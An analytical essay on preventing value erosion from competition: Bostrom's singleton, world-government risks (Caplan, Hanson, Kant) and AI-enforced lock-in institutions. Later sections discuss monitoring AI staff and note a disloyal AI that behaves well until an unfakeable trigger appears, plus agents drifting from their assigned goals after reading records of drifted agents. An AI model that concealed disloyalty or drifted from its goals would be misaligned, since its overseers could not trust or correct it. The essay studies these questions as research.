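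Millidge largely conceded the point. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, and that it did in human evolution. He added that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans or lead to values that people would think good. His talk is therefore a strong argument against the view that competition must destroy everything of value, but it gives little reason to rely on competition to preserve what is valuable.

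### What might survive among power-maximizers

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked what would be left if competition became so intense that only power-maximizers survived. He starts from the pessimistic assumption that when a process strongly favours one of two things, it tends to produce that one without the other, even if they used to occur together. On this assumption, good things are safe from competition only if they are necessary for power.

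Intelligence and knowledge would probably survive competition, because agents that compete across space need spacecraft and have to keep solving problems their rivals set them. Consciousness might survive too, if any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own states is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is so. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure, which would survive only if it somehow comes with getting what one wants. He also questions the hope that beauty follows from good design, as it seems to in a gazelle, because he finds missiles not very beautiful and factories only "okay".

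Cooperation would survive only where it gave a competitive advantage, which kindness to the weak does not. Variety is more likely to survive, because there may be no single best competitor. A shark, for example, beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A world of power-maximizers might therefore resemble a changing ecosystem more than endless identical paperclips. But that variety would be worth little if none of the creatures felt anything.

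An audience member suggested that competition might reward goodness, as markets reward firms that give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay, so two unconscious machines, one pursuing staples and the other paperclips, could both gain from trade in a world with no conscious beings.

None of this persuades Carlsmith to let competition run without limits. The goods most likely to survive may not be the ones that matter most, and such a world would still have wars. Consciousness would also make suffering possible. Carlsmith compares the result to present-day nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. Such a large gamble looks reasonable only if every way of limiting competition is at least as dangerous.

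### Doing nothing and the four questions

If competition is left to run, races that nobody wants will stop only where the racers learn to cooperate on their own. Millidge's mechanism might restrain neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly. It would restrain Hanson's settlers much less, because a colony at the frontier has little need for a good reputation among those it leaves behind.

Millidge hopes that a well-disposed majority of AI systems would band together against power-maximizers. He notes that being more powerful than any other system is very different from being more powerful than all of them combined, so a coalition could defeat one conspicuous rogue. But if the whole population gradually came to value power, as Hanson's settlers do, hardly any systems would be left to form the coalition.

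The proposal's main strengths are that it initially locks in nothing and puts nobody in charge, so it cannot make a founder's errors permanent. But power goes to whoever competes best, and humans would keep theirs only as long as more capable beings respected their property.

People could also begin without controls and add them later, but only for a limited time, as with Hanson's settlers. Doing nothing is therefore harder to correct than it looks. An em civilization could live through centuries in the time a human legislature takes to pass a law.

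### How competition could become permanent

Competition could end in lock-in by reaching a stable equilibrium, as it does at Hanson's frontier. Frequency-dependent selection could keep new strategies constantly replacing old ones in such a world. But the world's most important feature, that only competitive strategies last, would hardly ever change, so it would still be locked in by the probabilistic definition.

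Competition might also produce a final winner. Millidge calls a singleton "the fixed point" because he expects a world that reaches one never to leave it. Even a small risk then adds up over time. If a permanent singleton had a 0.1% chance of forming each century, the chance of one forming within 100,000 years would be about 63%.

AI could make a winner more likely by removing limits that past empires faced. A pharaoh had to send out generals who might want his throne, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge imagines minds merging into "super-minds" until joining one is better than staying outside. He hopes these would have broadly appealing values, since nobody who disliked paperclips would join a mind devoted to making them. His argument holds only if joining is voluntary. A commenter also noted that an agent with 1% of the bargaining power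 might accept a merged mind that gave its goals a weight of 1%, so humans who had already lost most of their power could expect their goals to get little weight.

Distance might prevent any single competitor from winning. Signals between neighbouring stars take years, so a mind spread across them could hardly think as one. It would have to rely on distant successors, whose values might diverge from its own. Millidge thinks that how fast values diverge will determine how far one set of them can spread. Beyond that distance, other minds with other values might go on competing indefinitely.

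## A singleton or a world government

The most direct alternative to unchecked competition is a single decision-maker above all the competitors. Alexander's Gardener is the best-known version, but Bostrom made a more careful case ten years earlier in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argued that evolution among future minds could gradually eliminate everything people care about, and that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. His conclusion leaves open whether the policy would need anything people would recognise as a government.

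### From fitness to a global policy

Together with his later work, Bostrom's argument comes to five claims:

1. The traits that help minds multiply may differ from the traits that make their lives worth having.
2. If minds vary, reproduce and compete without limit, the traits that help them multiply will eventually dominate.
3. Nobody can opt out alone, because those who keep a costly trait lose ground to rivals who drop it.
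4. Saving such traits therefore means changing what pays for everyone at once.
5. Only an agency without rivals can do that reliably.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) claims only that there is no firm reason to suppose evolution will always push in desirable directions. This is enough for his argument, because a serious chance of losing most of what matters would justify looking for a remedy.

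Bostrom noted in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that people today do not maximize their fitness, since they use contraception and spend years in education when they could be raising children. If conditions stayed the same for long enough, he would expect humans to evolve an aversion to contraceptives and a strong desire for big families. Culture could produce the same result sooner. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control. Hutterite women had nine children on average, and the community grew even though many members left. A community of 50,000 that had nine surviving children per couple and kept them all would pass eight billion people in eight generations. No community could sustain that growth, but the arithmetic shows how quickly a small group could come to dominate if its habits persisted.

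Uploads, which Hanson calls ems, could multiply much faster. Bostrom expects that they could soon have barely enough to live on unless something limited their reproduction.

The claim that nobody can opt out alone is the weakest of the five. It fails if a group can defend itself with few resources, or if it can match its rivals' growth now and use what it gains for what it values later. Bostrom's qualifier "under certain conditions" has to exclude these cases. The argument is strongest in a crowded world where attack is easy and valued traits take a lot of resources to maintain.

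### How much the word "singleton" covers

A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is an agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

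A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could meet this definition. Bostrom also includes cases with no central office. If every advanced culture accepted the same basic values, he would count the cultures and those values together as one agency. He also includes a moral code that spreads because its followers give one another preferential treatment.

To see how such a code could spread, suppose that following it costs an agent 2% of its income, and that preferential treatment would be worth 5% if everyone followed it. If a share q of agents follow the code, the preferential treatment is worth 5q%, so joining is profitable once q exceeds 40%. Below that point the code shrinks, and above it even agents who dislike the code have a reason to adopt it. This is true whatever the code requires, so a cruel code could take over the world in the same way, as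 long as its followers could recognise one another and punish cheats.

A singleton could also be almost invisible. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaves everyone to pursue their own goals. It might even encourage variety. He warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid and prone to expand, like a large human bureaucracy.

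Because "singleton" is defined so broadly, the claim that only a singleton can coordinate the world is nearly true by definition. If a set of treaties could reliably stop every destructive race and could not break down, Bostrom would probably call it a singleton. His argument therefore supports effective global coordination, and anyone who wants a world government has to show separately that weaker arrangements would fail. In practice, it may be hard to tell a world government from a weaker arrangement. Assadi, for example, is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789).

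### Changing which traits pay

Bostrom says a singleton could deliberately reshape the "fitness function", which is how a mind's traits affect the number of copies or descendants it leaves. It could do this without forbidding anything. Suppose each mind earns 100 units per period and its lineage grows in proportion to what it reinvests. Music-lovers spend 10 units on music and reinvest 90, while pure workers reinvest all 100. Without intervention, pure workers eventually make up nearly the whole population.

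If the two groups are equally numerous, a tax of 5 on each pure worker, paid to the music-lovers, leaves everyone with 95 to reinvest, so neither group grows faster than the other. The necessary tax rises with the music-lovers' share of the population. It is 2.5 when they are a quarter, because three workers support each music-lover, and 7.5 when they are three-quarters.

The scheme fails if the workers can move somewhere without the tax. Their descendants would multiply faster there and could eventually return in overwhelming numbers, so the policy has to cover everyone. The scheme also fails if workers can pretend to enjoy music. A commenter on *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a transcript of a conversation between two members of a discussion group, recalled that Soviet rulers could not make the goods recorded on paper match the goods that existed. A government that rewards a trait has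 to be able to tell who really has it, and nobody knows how to do that for traits such as consciousness.

Such a policy would also be hard to reverse. Paying music-lovers to multiply produces more music-lovers, who will then vote to continue the payments. If the founders chose the wrong traits, later generations might be the least likely to notice, because the policy would have shaped their values.

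### How a world government might form

Assadi describes two main routes. Countries might merge more or less voluntarily, or one of them might conquer the rest.

History seems to trend towards union. Small bands gave way to farming settlements, then to large states and a world economy with a few superpowers. Bostrom cites a similar trend as one reason to think a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Assadi replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world. There have been rival powers throughout human history, and one could just as easily extrapolate from that.

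A voluntary merger could start from existing global bodies, but most have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help if it concludes that they are trying to build weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it cannot send an army to stop them. Assadi says that if such bodies gained the power to enforce their decisions directly, they would become a world government.

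Informal convergence may matter more. Countries with very different politics have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into a single global elite whose members care about one another's approval. The push toward global unification could also come from an unexpected source. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam a few decades later.

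Conquest might follow if one country's economy grew much faster than all the others. Britain produced about 1% of the world's output before the industrial revolution and about 15% afterwards. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15%, roughly that of China or the United States, to something like 95%.

That would require a much larger change. Britain's output relative to the rest of the world rose from 1/99 to 15/85, a factor of about 17. The same factor would take a country from 15% of world output to about 76%. To get from 15% to 95%, it would have to grow by a factor of about 108 relative to everyone else. If it grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, this would take about 47 years, which gives rivals plenty of time to copy the leader or arm against it. With a 50-point lead, it would take about nine years.

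Even a large economic lead might not be enough for one country to control the others. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A much smaller economic lead could be enough if one nuclear power learned to block other countries' missiles.

How a world government forms affects what kind of government it becomes. States that merge by agreement can demand guarantees first, while a conqueror doesn't have to offer any. Bostrom argues that a singleton people create in advance might share the benefits of a new technology more fairly than one created by whoever gets the technology first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, Rousseau argued that the evils committed on the way to a world government could outweigh anything it achieved.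 But Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes be costly and dangerous too.

### The powers it would need

Bostrom examines the necessary powers most closely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about a different danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and even a tiny number of people willing to use it could have ruined most cities.

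Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

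Protection against every kind of black ball would require both preventive policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI systems interpret the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output.

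Global governance would deal with governments that have their own reasons to use a dangerous technology, or that refuse to police their citizens. For example, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. It might keep some weapons itself in case anyone cheated.

Bostrom calls a system that someone could easily turn to oppression "turnkey totalitarianism". As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate and showing each official only the information they need. He thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle to building this, though it is uncertain whether anyone would manage it in practice. He also argues that waiting has risks. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades without removing it, and a new weapon might leave only days to respond. A surveillance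 system built carefully in calm times might even be less likely to end in tyranny than one rushed into service during a crisis.

Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build these powers. He concentrates on one reason for building them and says that his short treatment of the objections does not mean they are weak. Citing the paper as a case for world government therefore overstates his position.

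The powers Bostrom describes also don't match what a singleton would need to prevent value erosion. His preventive policing is for acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. Competitive practices are often popular with the people who profit from them. In one of his scenarios, an ordinary profitable activity would devastate civilization if half the population took part, and he thinks a gain of less than 1% of income might tempt that many. A government that wanted to protect uncompetitive traits would therefore have to overrule ordinary people far more often than one that only tried to stop terrorists.

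A world government might not have to watch everyone constantly. Bostrom notes that when harm builds up slowly, as with pollution, a government can punish offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Selection usually takes many generations, so periodic inspections, like tax audits, might be more useful than constant surveillance. Minds that can copy themselves would be harder to police this way, because a hidden group of them could go through that many generations before an inspection.

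### Whether a world tyranny would last

A singleton that worked could end races that nobody wants and restrain power-maximizers who would refuse any treaty. The serious objections concern what happens if it goes wrong. Bostrom accepts that a bad state today faces several outside checks that a bad singleton would not. Rivals may overtake or invade the state, its people may leave, better technology reaches it from abroad, and happier societies elsewhere inspire reform.

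The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* puts most weight on the loss of emigration. People who can "vote with their feet" have some protection even where their ballots have little effect, and a world state would leave them nowhere to go.

Caplan gives the most detailed account of the danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or the world has been lucky.

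Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. While freer countries exist, the regime must either let future leaders learn from them, which undermines their belief, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan adds that stagnation could make it more stable, because officials can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than they can work out which changes are safe. He sees any technology that solves the succession problem as the other great danger, and AI systems that never die or change their goals are an obvious candidate.

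Caplan estimates a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He admits that this involves guesswork. The estimate combines the chance that a world government forms with the chance that it then turns totalitarian, and the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to create one. If a world government has a 50% chance of forming in that period, his estimate implies about a one in ten chance that it would become a lasting tyranny. If it has only a 10% chance of forming, the implied chance rises to one in two.

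He concludes that people who want to unite the world against global threats should consider whether unification is the greater threat. He thinks the twentieth century shows that inaction is underrated, since many problems that seemed intolerable turned out to be less bad than the attempted cures. This is a fair warning about exaggerated fears, but it applies less to value erosion, because a world whose values had eroded might no longer want to fix the problem. A country that did nothing about poverty could still try something else later.

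One reply is that a lasting world tyranny requires several unlikely steps. *Stable totalitarianism* says that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This is a good reply to the worry that some existing dictatorship will conquer everyone, but a weaker defence of world government, which would already have completed the hardest step.

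A better reply appeared in the comments on Caplan's 2005 post. One commenter had argued that governments already disregard their constitutions, and would do so much more readily if their subjects could not leave. A supporter of a planned world federation answered that dictators usually justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have. The supporter added that a world government would not need an ordinary army, so a would-be dictator would not have one to corrupt. Both commenters seem right. A world government would have fewer excuses for seizing power, but it would also have less to fear if it seized power without an excuse.

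### Decay without rivals

Hanson objects that a government without competitors may get worse. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he compares systems that renew themselves with systems that decay. Biospheres accumulate innovations, while the organisms in them age and die. Large software systems become so entangled that changing one part breaks others, and people eventually replace them. Legal codes also grow more complicated, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Empires rise and fall, and old firms grow more slowly than young ones, though they are no more likely to die. Hanson later added a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), who found signs that premodern states became more fragile as they aged.

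In most of these cases, something new replaces whatever has decayed. Industries keep improving because new firms overtake old ones, and they innovate much less when a few firms dominate. Hanson asks, without answering, whether global governance is more like an open industry or a single ageing firm. All the evidence is by analogy with systems that had competitors. A world government might resemble them or decay in ways nobody has seen.

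One of the speakers in *A Brief Chat on World Government* argued more firmly that large organisations tend towards dysfunction and only competition keeps them working. A commenter objected that the United States government would probably behave much the same if no other country could trade with it, attack it or attract its citizens, because its behaviour depends mostly on domestic politics. The other speaker replied that without outside pressure the individual American states would have less reason to stay together and would probably break apart. Nobody can test this, but one possible compromise is a coordinating body above smaller states that still compete in trade, culture and sport. Bostrom likewise suggests that a good singleton could contain many different societies. People could then still compare their own society with others, as long as the body at the top allowed it.

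The prediction that a government without rivals will decay partly conflicts with the prediction that it could become a lasting tyranny. If such governments fall apart, a totalitarian one should too, and the totalitarianism Caplan fears would be temporary. The worst case is a government that stays in power while getting worse at everything else.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson warns that a world government could be dangerous even without decaying, if it were good at pursuing the wrong goals. He thinks that today's kinds of government could not manage the whole world and would probably not last long if they tried. But he has long promoted "futarchy", a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, it could make a world government competent. Such a government might aim to survive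 as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. It could then prevent any rival from emerging while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Better institutions would therefore answer Hanson's objection that a world government couldn't do its job, but they would also make its mistakes more dangerous.

### Kant's universal monarchy

Immanuel Kant raised similar worries in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* discusses the passage where he prefers many independent states, even at the risk of war, to one power that outgrows the rest and becomes a "universal monarchy". He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory expands, so such a monarchy would become "a soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

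Scholars disagree about how broadly Kant's objection to a world state applies. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld thinks that Kant opposed only the violent formation of such a state and did not claim that it would be especially likely to become despotic. On her reading, the passage doesn't count against a voluntary union. But Kant's stated reason is that law weakens with distance, which seems to apply however the state was formed.

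Modern technology weakens that reason. An eighteenth-century ruler needed months to send an order across an ocean and hear back, whereas the operators of Bostrom's freedom tags would hear about a crime as it happened. But this doesn't help much with despotism. In Kant's account, the weakness of distant laws also eventually brings the despot down, so a despotic government that could enforce its laws everywhere might never collapse into anarchy.

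### Selection inside the government

People would still compete for office even if states no longer competed with each other. Hanson notes that as outside threats weaken, political groups are freer to fight one another over spoils and to entrench themselves. Those who most want power might then rise to the top, and the singleton could acquire power-maximizing values even without an outside rival.

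The effect can be large even if each step favours such people only slightly. Suppose that one in ten new officials wants power for its own sake, and that these officials are 1.5 times as likely as others to win each promotion. After six promotions, the ratio of power-seekers to others is

(1/9) × 1.5^6 ≈ 1.27

so they hold about 56% of the top posts. If the government could reduce their advantage to 1.1 times, they would hold only about 16%.

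A singleton could try to reshape this contest as well, by choosing some officials by lot, limiting their terms, or dividing powers between branches that check one another. National governments use all of these methods with some success, but they also have neighbours, exiles and foreign newspapers to expose their failures. A world government would lack these outside critics, and the officials who had to enforce its rules would themselves have gained their posts through the contest. Replacing them with AI systems might end the struggle for promotion, but the question would then be who sets those systems' goals.

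### When the gamble would be worth taking

Suppose that the best outcome a singleton could bring is worth 1, that continued competition is worth c, and that a bad singleton is worth b. If p is the chance that the singleton is good, creating it has the higher expected value when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × b > c

which gives a break-even point of

p = (c − b) / (1 − b)

For illustration, say a good singleton is worth 1, competition is worth 0.3 and a bad singleton is worth 0. A singleton then has a higher expected value than competition only if its chance of being good exceeds 30%. If a bad singleton is instead worth −0.5, perhaps because it causes suffering on a huge scale, that chance must exceed 0.8/1.5, or about 53%.

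These thresholds hold only if a bad singleton stays bad forever. A real chance of later correction raises the expected value of the bad outcome and lowers the threshold. But an arrangement that lets reformers gain power in a bad singleton may also let usurpers gain power in a good one. The table shows how much this matters when competition is worth 0.3 and an uncorrected bad singleton is worth −0.5.

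| What can happen later | Value of starting with a good singleton | Value of starting with a bad singleton | Chance of a good one needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | −0.5 | 53% |
| Half of bad singletons break up, and competition resumes | 1 | −0.1 | 36% |
| Half of bad singletons become good | 1 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Half of bad singletons break up, and a fifth of good ones turn bad | 0.7 | −0.1 | 50% |

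The improvement is large if people can reform a bad singleton into a good one, and moderate if they can only destroy it. It almost disappears if the same openness lets one in five good singletons go bad. A useful means of correction would therefore have to work much better against bad rulers than against good ones. Elections do this to some degree, since people are more eager to remove a government that harms them, but only if the government has not already altered voters' judgement.

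If the future is very long, a thousand years of bad government before reform would be terrible for those who lived through it but would still leave most of the future's value intact. Even a 1% chance of reform each century adds up to about an 87% chance over 20,000 years. It would be disastrous if the chance of reform fell towards zero, as it might if each generation of rulers learned how to prevent the last few kinds of revolt.

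The result also depends on how bad competition is. Suppose a bad singleton is worth −0.5. Hanson might value competition at 0.8, and a singleton would then need about an 87% chance of being good to be the better choice. Someone who expects competition to end in Alexander's economy without people might value it at 0, which would lower the threshold to 33%. People who agree about the risk of tyranny may therefore still disagree about world government, only because they expect different outcomes without one.

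Competition also has some value because it leaves open the option of creating a singleton later. Suppose a singleton created today had a 50% chance of being good. If a good one is worth 1 and a bad one −0.5, with no later correction, its expected value is 0.25, slightly less than the 0.3 from competition. If waiting for better institutions raised the chance to 70%, the expected value would rise to 0.55. Even with a 20% risk that it would then be too late to create one, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5, twice as much as acting now.

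The greatest threat to this plan is that somebody settles space in the meantime. One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* proposed banning colonies on other planets until a good world government existed, because the speed of light would make distant colonies hard to govern. The same speaker then recognized that enforcing the ban everywhere would require something very like a world government.

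## Institutions staffed and enforced by AI

Human officials are a weak point in any world government because some will want power more than they want to uphold its rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove this weakness. They describe an institution whose administrators, soldiers and judges are all AI systems loyal to one set of goals, and think it could pursue those goals for at least millions of years. The goals could be almost anything, including banning certain weapons, keeping decisions democratic or making everyone revere a particular religion. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would build it.

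### Storing values in minds

The institution needs a lasting record of its purpose, and written documents leave too much out. People still read the Bible, but they can't ask its authors about technologies that did not exist when they wrote it. If scientists learn to emulate human brains, the institution's founders could leave copies of themselves to answer such questions, and wake one for each hard case. Otherwise, they could teach an AI system what they meant by a phrase such as "preserving democracy", and leave it enough information about themselves to predict what they would have said.

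MacAskill's Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares consulting the stored mind to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. In his version, all police and military AI systems would obey that mind's rulings.

A stored mind is data, and hardware faults can corrupt data. The simplest form of digital error correction is to keep several copies and follow the majority. Suppose there are five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of error. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

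10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about once in 100,000 cases. With nine copies, it would happen about once in 80 million. Because errors become rare so quickly, a very long computation needs only a little more duplicate hardware than a short one.

Keeping copies far apart protects against larger accidents. Suppose ten sites each hold a full copy, each has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the institution rebuilds any lost site before the next year begins. The chance of losing all ten in any one year is 10⁻²⁰, or about one in 100 million over a trillion years.

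### Mistakes that every copy shares

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but a worldwide disaster could destroy every site at once. Ord estimated the risk of a natural existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10,000. If that rate never changed, a civilization would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an AI civilization would be much more likely to survive such disasters. Biological pathogens do not infect computers, and nuclear power could keep them running through years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

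Errors of judgement are a harder problem. Finnveden and his co-authors propose having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on difficult decisions, which would cancel out any effectively random drift. But if one case in 1,000 contains something that misleads every system, the majority will be wrong in at least one case in 1,000, however many systems vote.

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would probably not have happened even once if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. In the mathematical model of *State-dependent error correlations shape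 voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), shared errors leave even a very large committee with some chance of being wrong.

None of this research tested AGI, but an institution made of copies of one mind would have unusually similar voters. Voting would protect it well against accidents but do little about a founder's mistake that every copy inherited.

### Keeping the goals from changing

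Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that learns may change its own goals even when it runs without errors. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences can shift them. The same may be true of AGI. Goals also depend on concepts, so an AI that protects people would behave differently if its idea of a person changed.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes giving the least power to the AI systems that have changed most since their last check. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, present the evidence to each in a different order, and have them discuss the answer. For work that requires long experience, such as scientific research, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would supervise the AI researchers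 and approve every new design.

The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises and, if possible, read their internal computations. A disloyal system might behave well until it saw a signal that the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. As a precaution, the institution could place a system under supervision whenever such a signal appears.

Resetting an AI system is less useful if it learns bad habits from its predecessors. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes AI agents that had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but they often drifted when given records of weaker agents that had drifted. An AI judge that has been reset still has to learn about a case from somebody, so the institution would have to control its case files as carefully as it controls its judges.

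The institution could refuse to consider any argument that kept changing its AI systems' goals. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress. Even incoherent values could then survive, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. These methods could also be terrible for the AI systems if those systems are conscious, a question that Finnveden and his co-authors raise but leave aside.

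### Replacing people who could rebel

Rulers depend on people who can turn against them. A coup can succeed if soldiers join it or stand aside. If an institution had loyal AI systems to do the soldiers' work and run the farms and power stations, people could no longer threaten it by refusing to cooperate.

Opponents could still revolt if they had enough force. The argument therefore assumes a "dominant institution", which starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and tries to keep it. Such an institution could build far more loyal AI systems than there were humans or disloyal machines, and could even assign one to watch each person. At the 2022 prices in *AGI and Lock-in*, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. Historically, the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years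 later the same watcher might cost between about $290 and $15,000 a year.

Such close surveillance is probably unnecessary. Finnveden and his co-authors think the institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring powerful weapons or leaving for space. It might also have to suppress ideas that could destabilise its AI systems. They are least sure about cybersecurity, because a hack that a decentralised world would survive might do worldwide damage in a centralised one.

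### Why past instability may be a poor guide

No state has lasted for close to a million years, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove the main reasons for this. One is invasion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it, and the Aztec empire fell after about a century. An institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Another is new technology, which can spread new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop once there was nothing important left to invent, or might stop much earlier if one institution was so dominant that no invention could help its rivals enough to threaten it. A third is coups and revolts, which loyal AI systems would prevent.

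Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, used data on political leaders to estimate that ending ageing would add only about four years to authoritarian rulers' average of roughly 12 years in power (interview in Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). Caplan, by contrast, thought there was an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

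Both could be right, since the average effect can be small even when a few cases are extreme. If ending ageing made no difference to 99% of dictators but gave the other 1% an extra 400 years each, the average would rise by only four years. *When Dictators Die* gives another reason not to expect too much change when a ruler dies: the system the ruler built usually survives.

Sandberg explains his estimate by saying that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and most fall to the dangerous people around them. AI systems would replace those people. His estimate suggests that immortality alone would do little to preserve a dictatorship, but we can't infer the same about immortality combined with a perfectly loyal staff.

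### Millions of years and trillions of years

Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid". They are less certain that people can align AGI with chosen goals and keep it aligned. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't show they have ruled out every source of drift.

They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because that would require no growth or new technology. Lasting trillions of years would require leaving Earth and surviving physical events that nobody can yet predict. Leaving aside aliens, they still think a society that lasts that long is more likely than not to be possible, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

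The two time spans have conflicting requirements. An institution that stops learning can avoid drift, but it will be destroyed with the Earth unless it already knows how to leave. If it keeps learning, it may find a way to leave, but it has to rely on the methods for preventing drift, which are the least certain part of the argument. The case that an institution could last a million years is therefore much stronger if it stagnates, which most people would not want.

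### A compromise or a tyranny

AI-enforced institutions could be a powerful remedy for value erosion. Groups with different values could design AI systems to pursue a compromise between those values, then give the systems enough military power to enforce it. The systems could stop an arms race, limit how fast digital minds multiply, or prevent power-maximizers from gaining influence.

Competition would also have less effect on the enforcers themselves. Diseases evolve because copying errors produce variants, some of which spread better than others. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that error correction could almost eliminate such variants among computer viruses. It should do the same for the institution's staff. If every official is a recently reset copy of the same mind, ambitious officials can't gradually displace loyal ones.

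Institutions staffed and enforced by AI could preserve bad goals as well as good ones. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind or training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not need to watch their subjects, because they could design new people who approved of the regime. MacAskill also thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

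A compromise could go wrong too. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could enforce agreements indefinitely, even if all the parties came to regret them.

### Leaving some ways to change

AI-enforced institutions can still allow some change. Under the option that Finnveden and his co-authors favour, change can come only through endorsed processes such as voting or moral reflection. This could prevent armed revolts while still letting voters replace the laws. It is the most attractive version of their proposal, but somebody has to decide what counts as a fair vote or genuine reflection.

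If the founders permanently fix the definition of voting, they also fix who can vote, including which kinds of digital minds. If later voters can change the definition, a majority can exclude its opponents or abolish elections. The founders could leave disputed cases to an AI guardian, but that guardian would have the final say over the one process that was supposed to control it.

Requiring rule changes to win several votes might help block harmful ones, though it would also block some beneficial ones. Suppose a harmful change has a 10% chance of winning any one vote and a beneficial change has an 80% chance. If a change has to win three independent votes, the harmful one passes 0.1% of the time and the beneficial one about 51%. The votes would not be independent, however, if the winners of the first could design the voters in the second.

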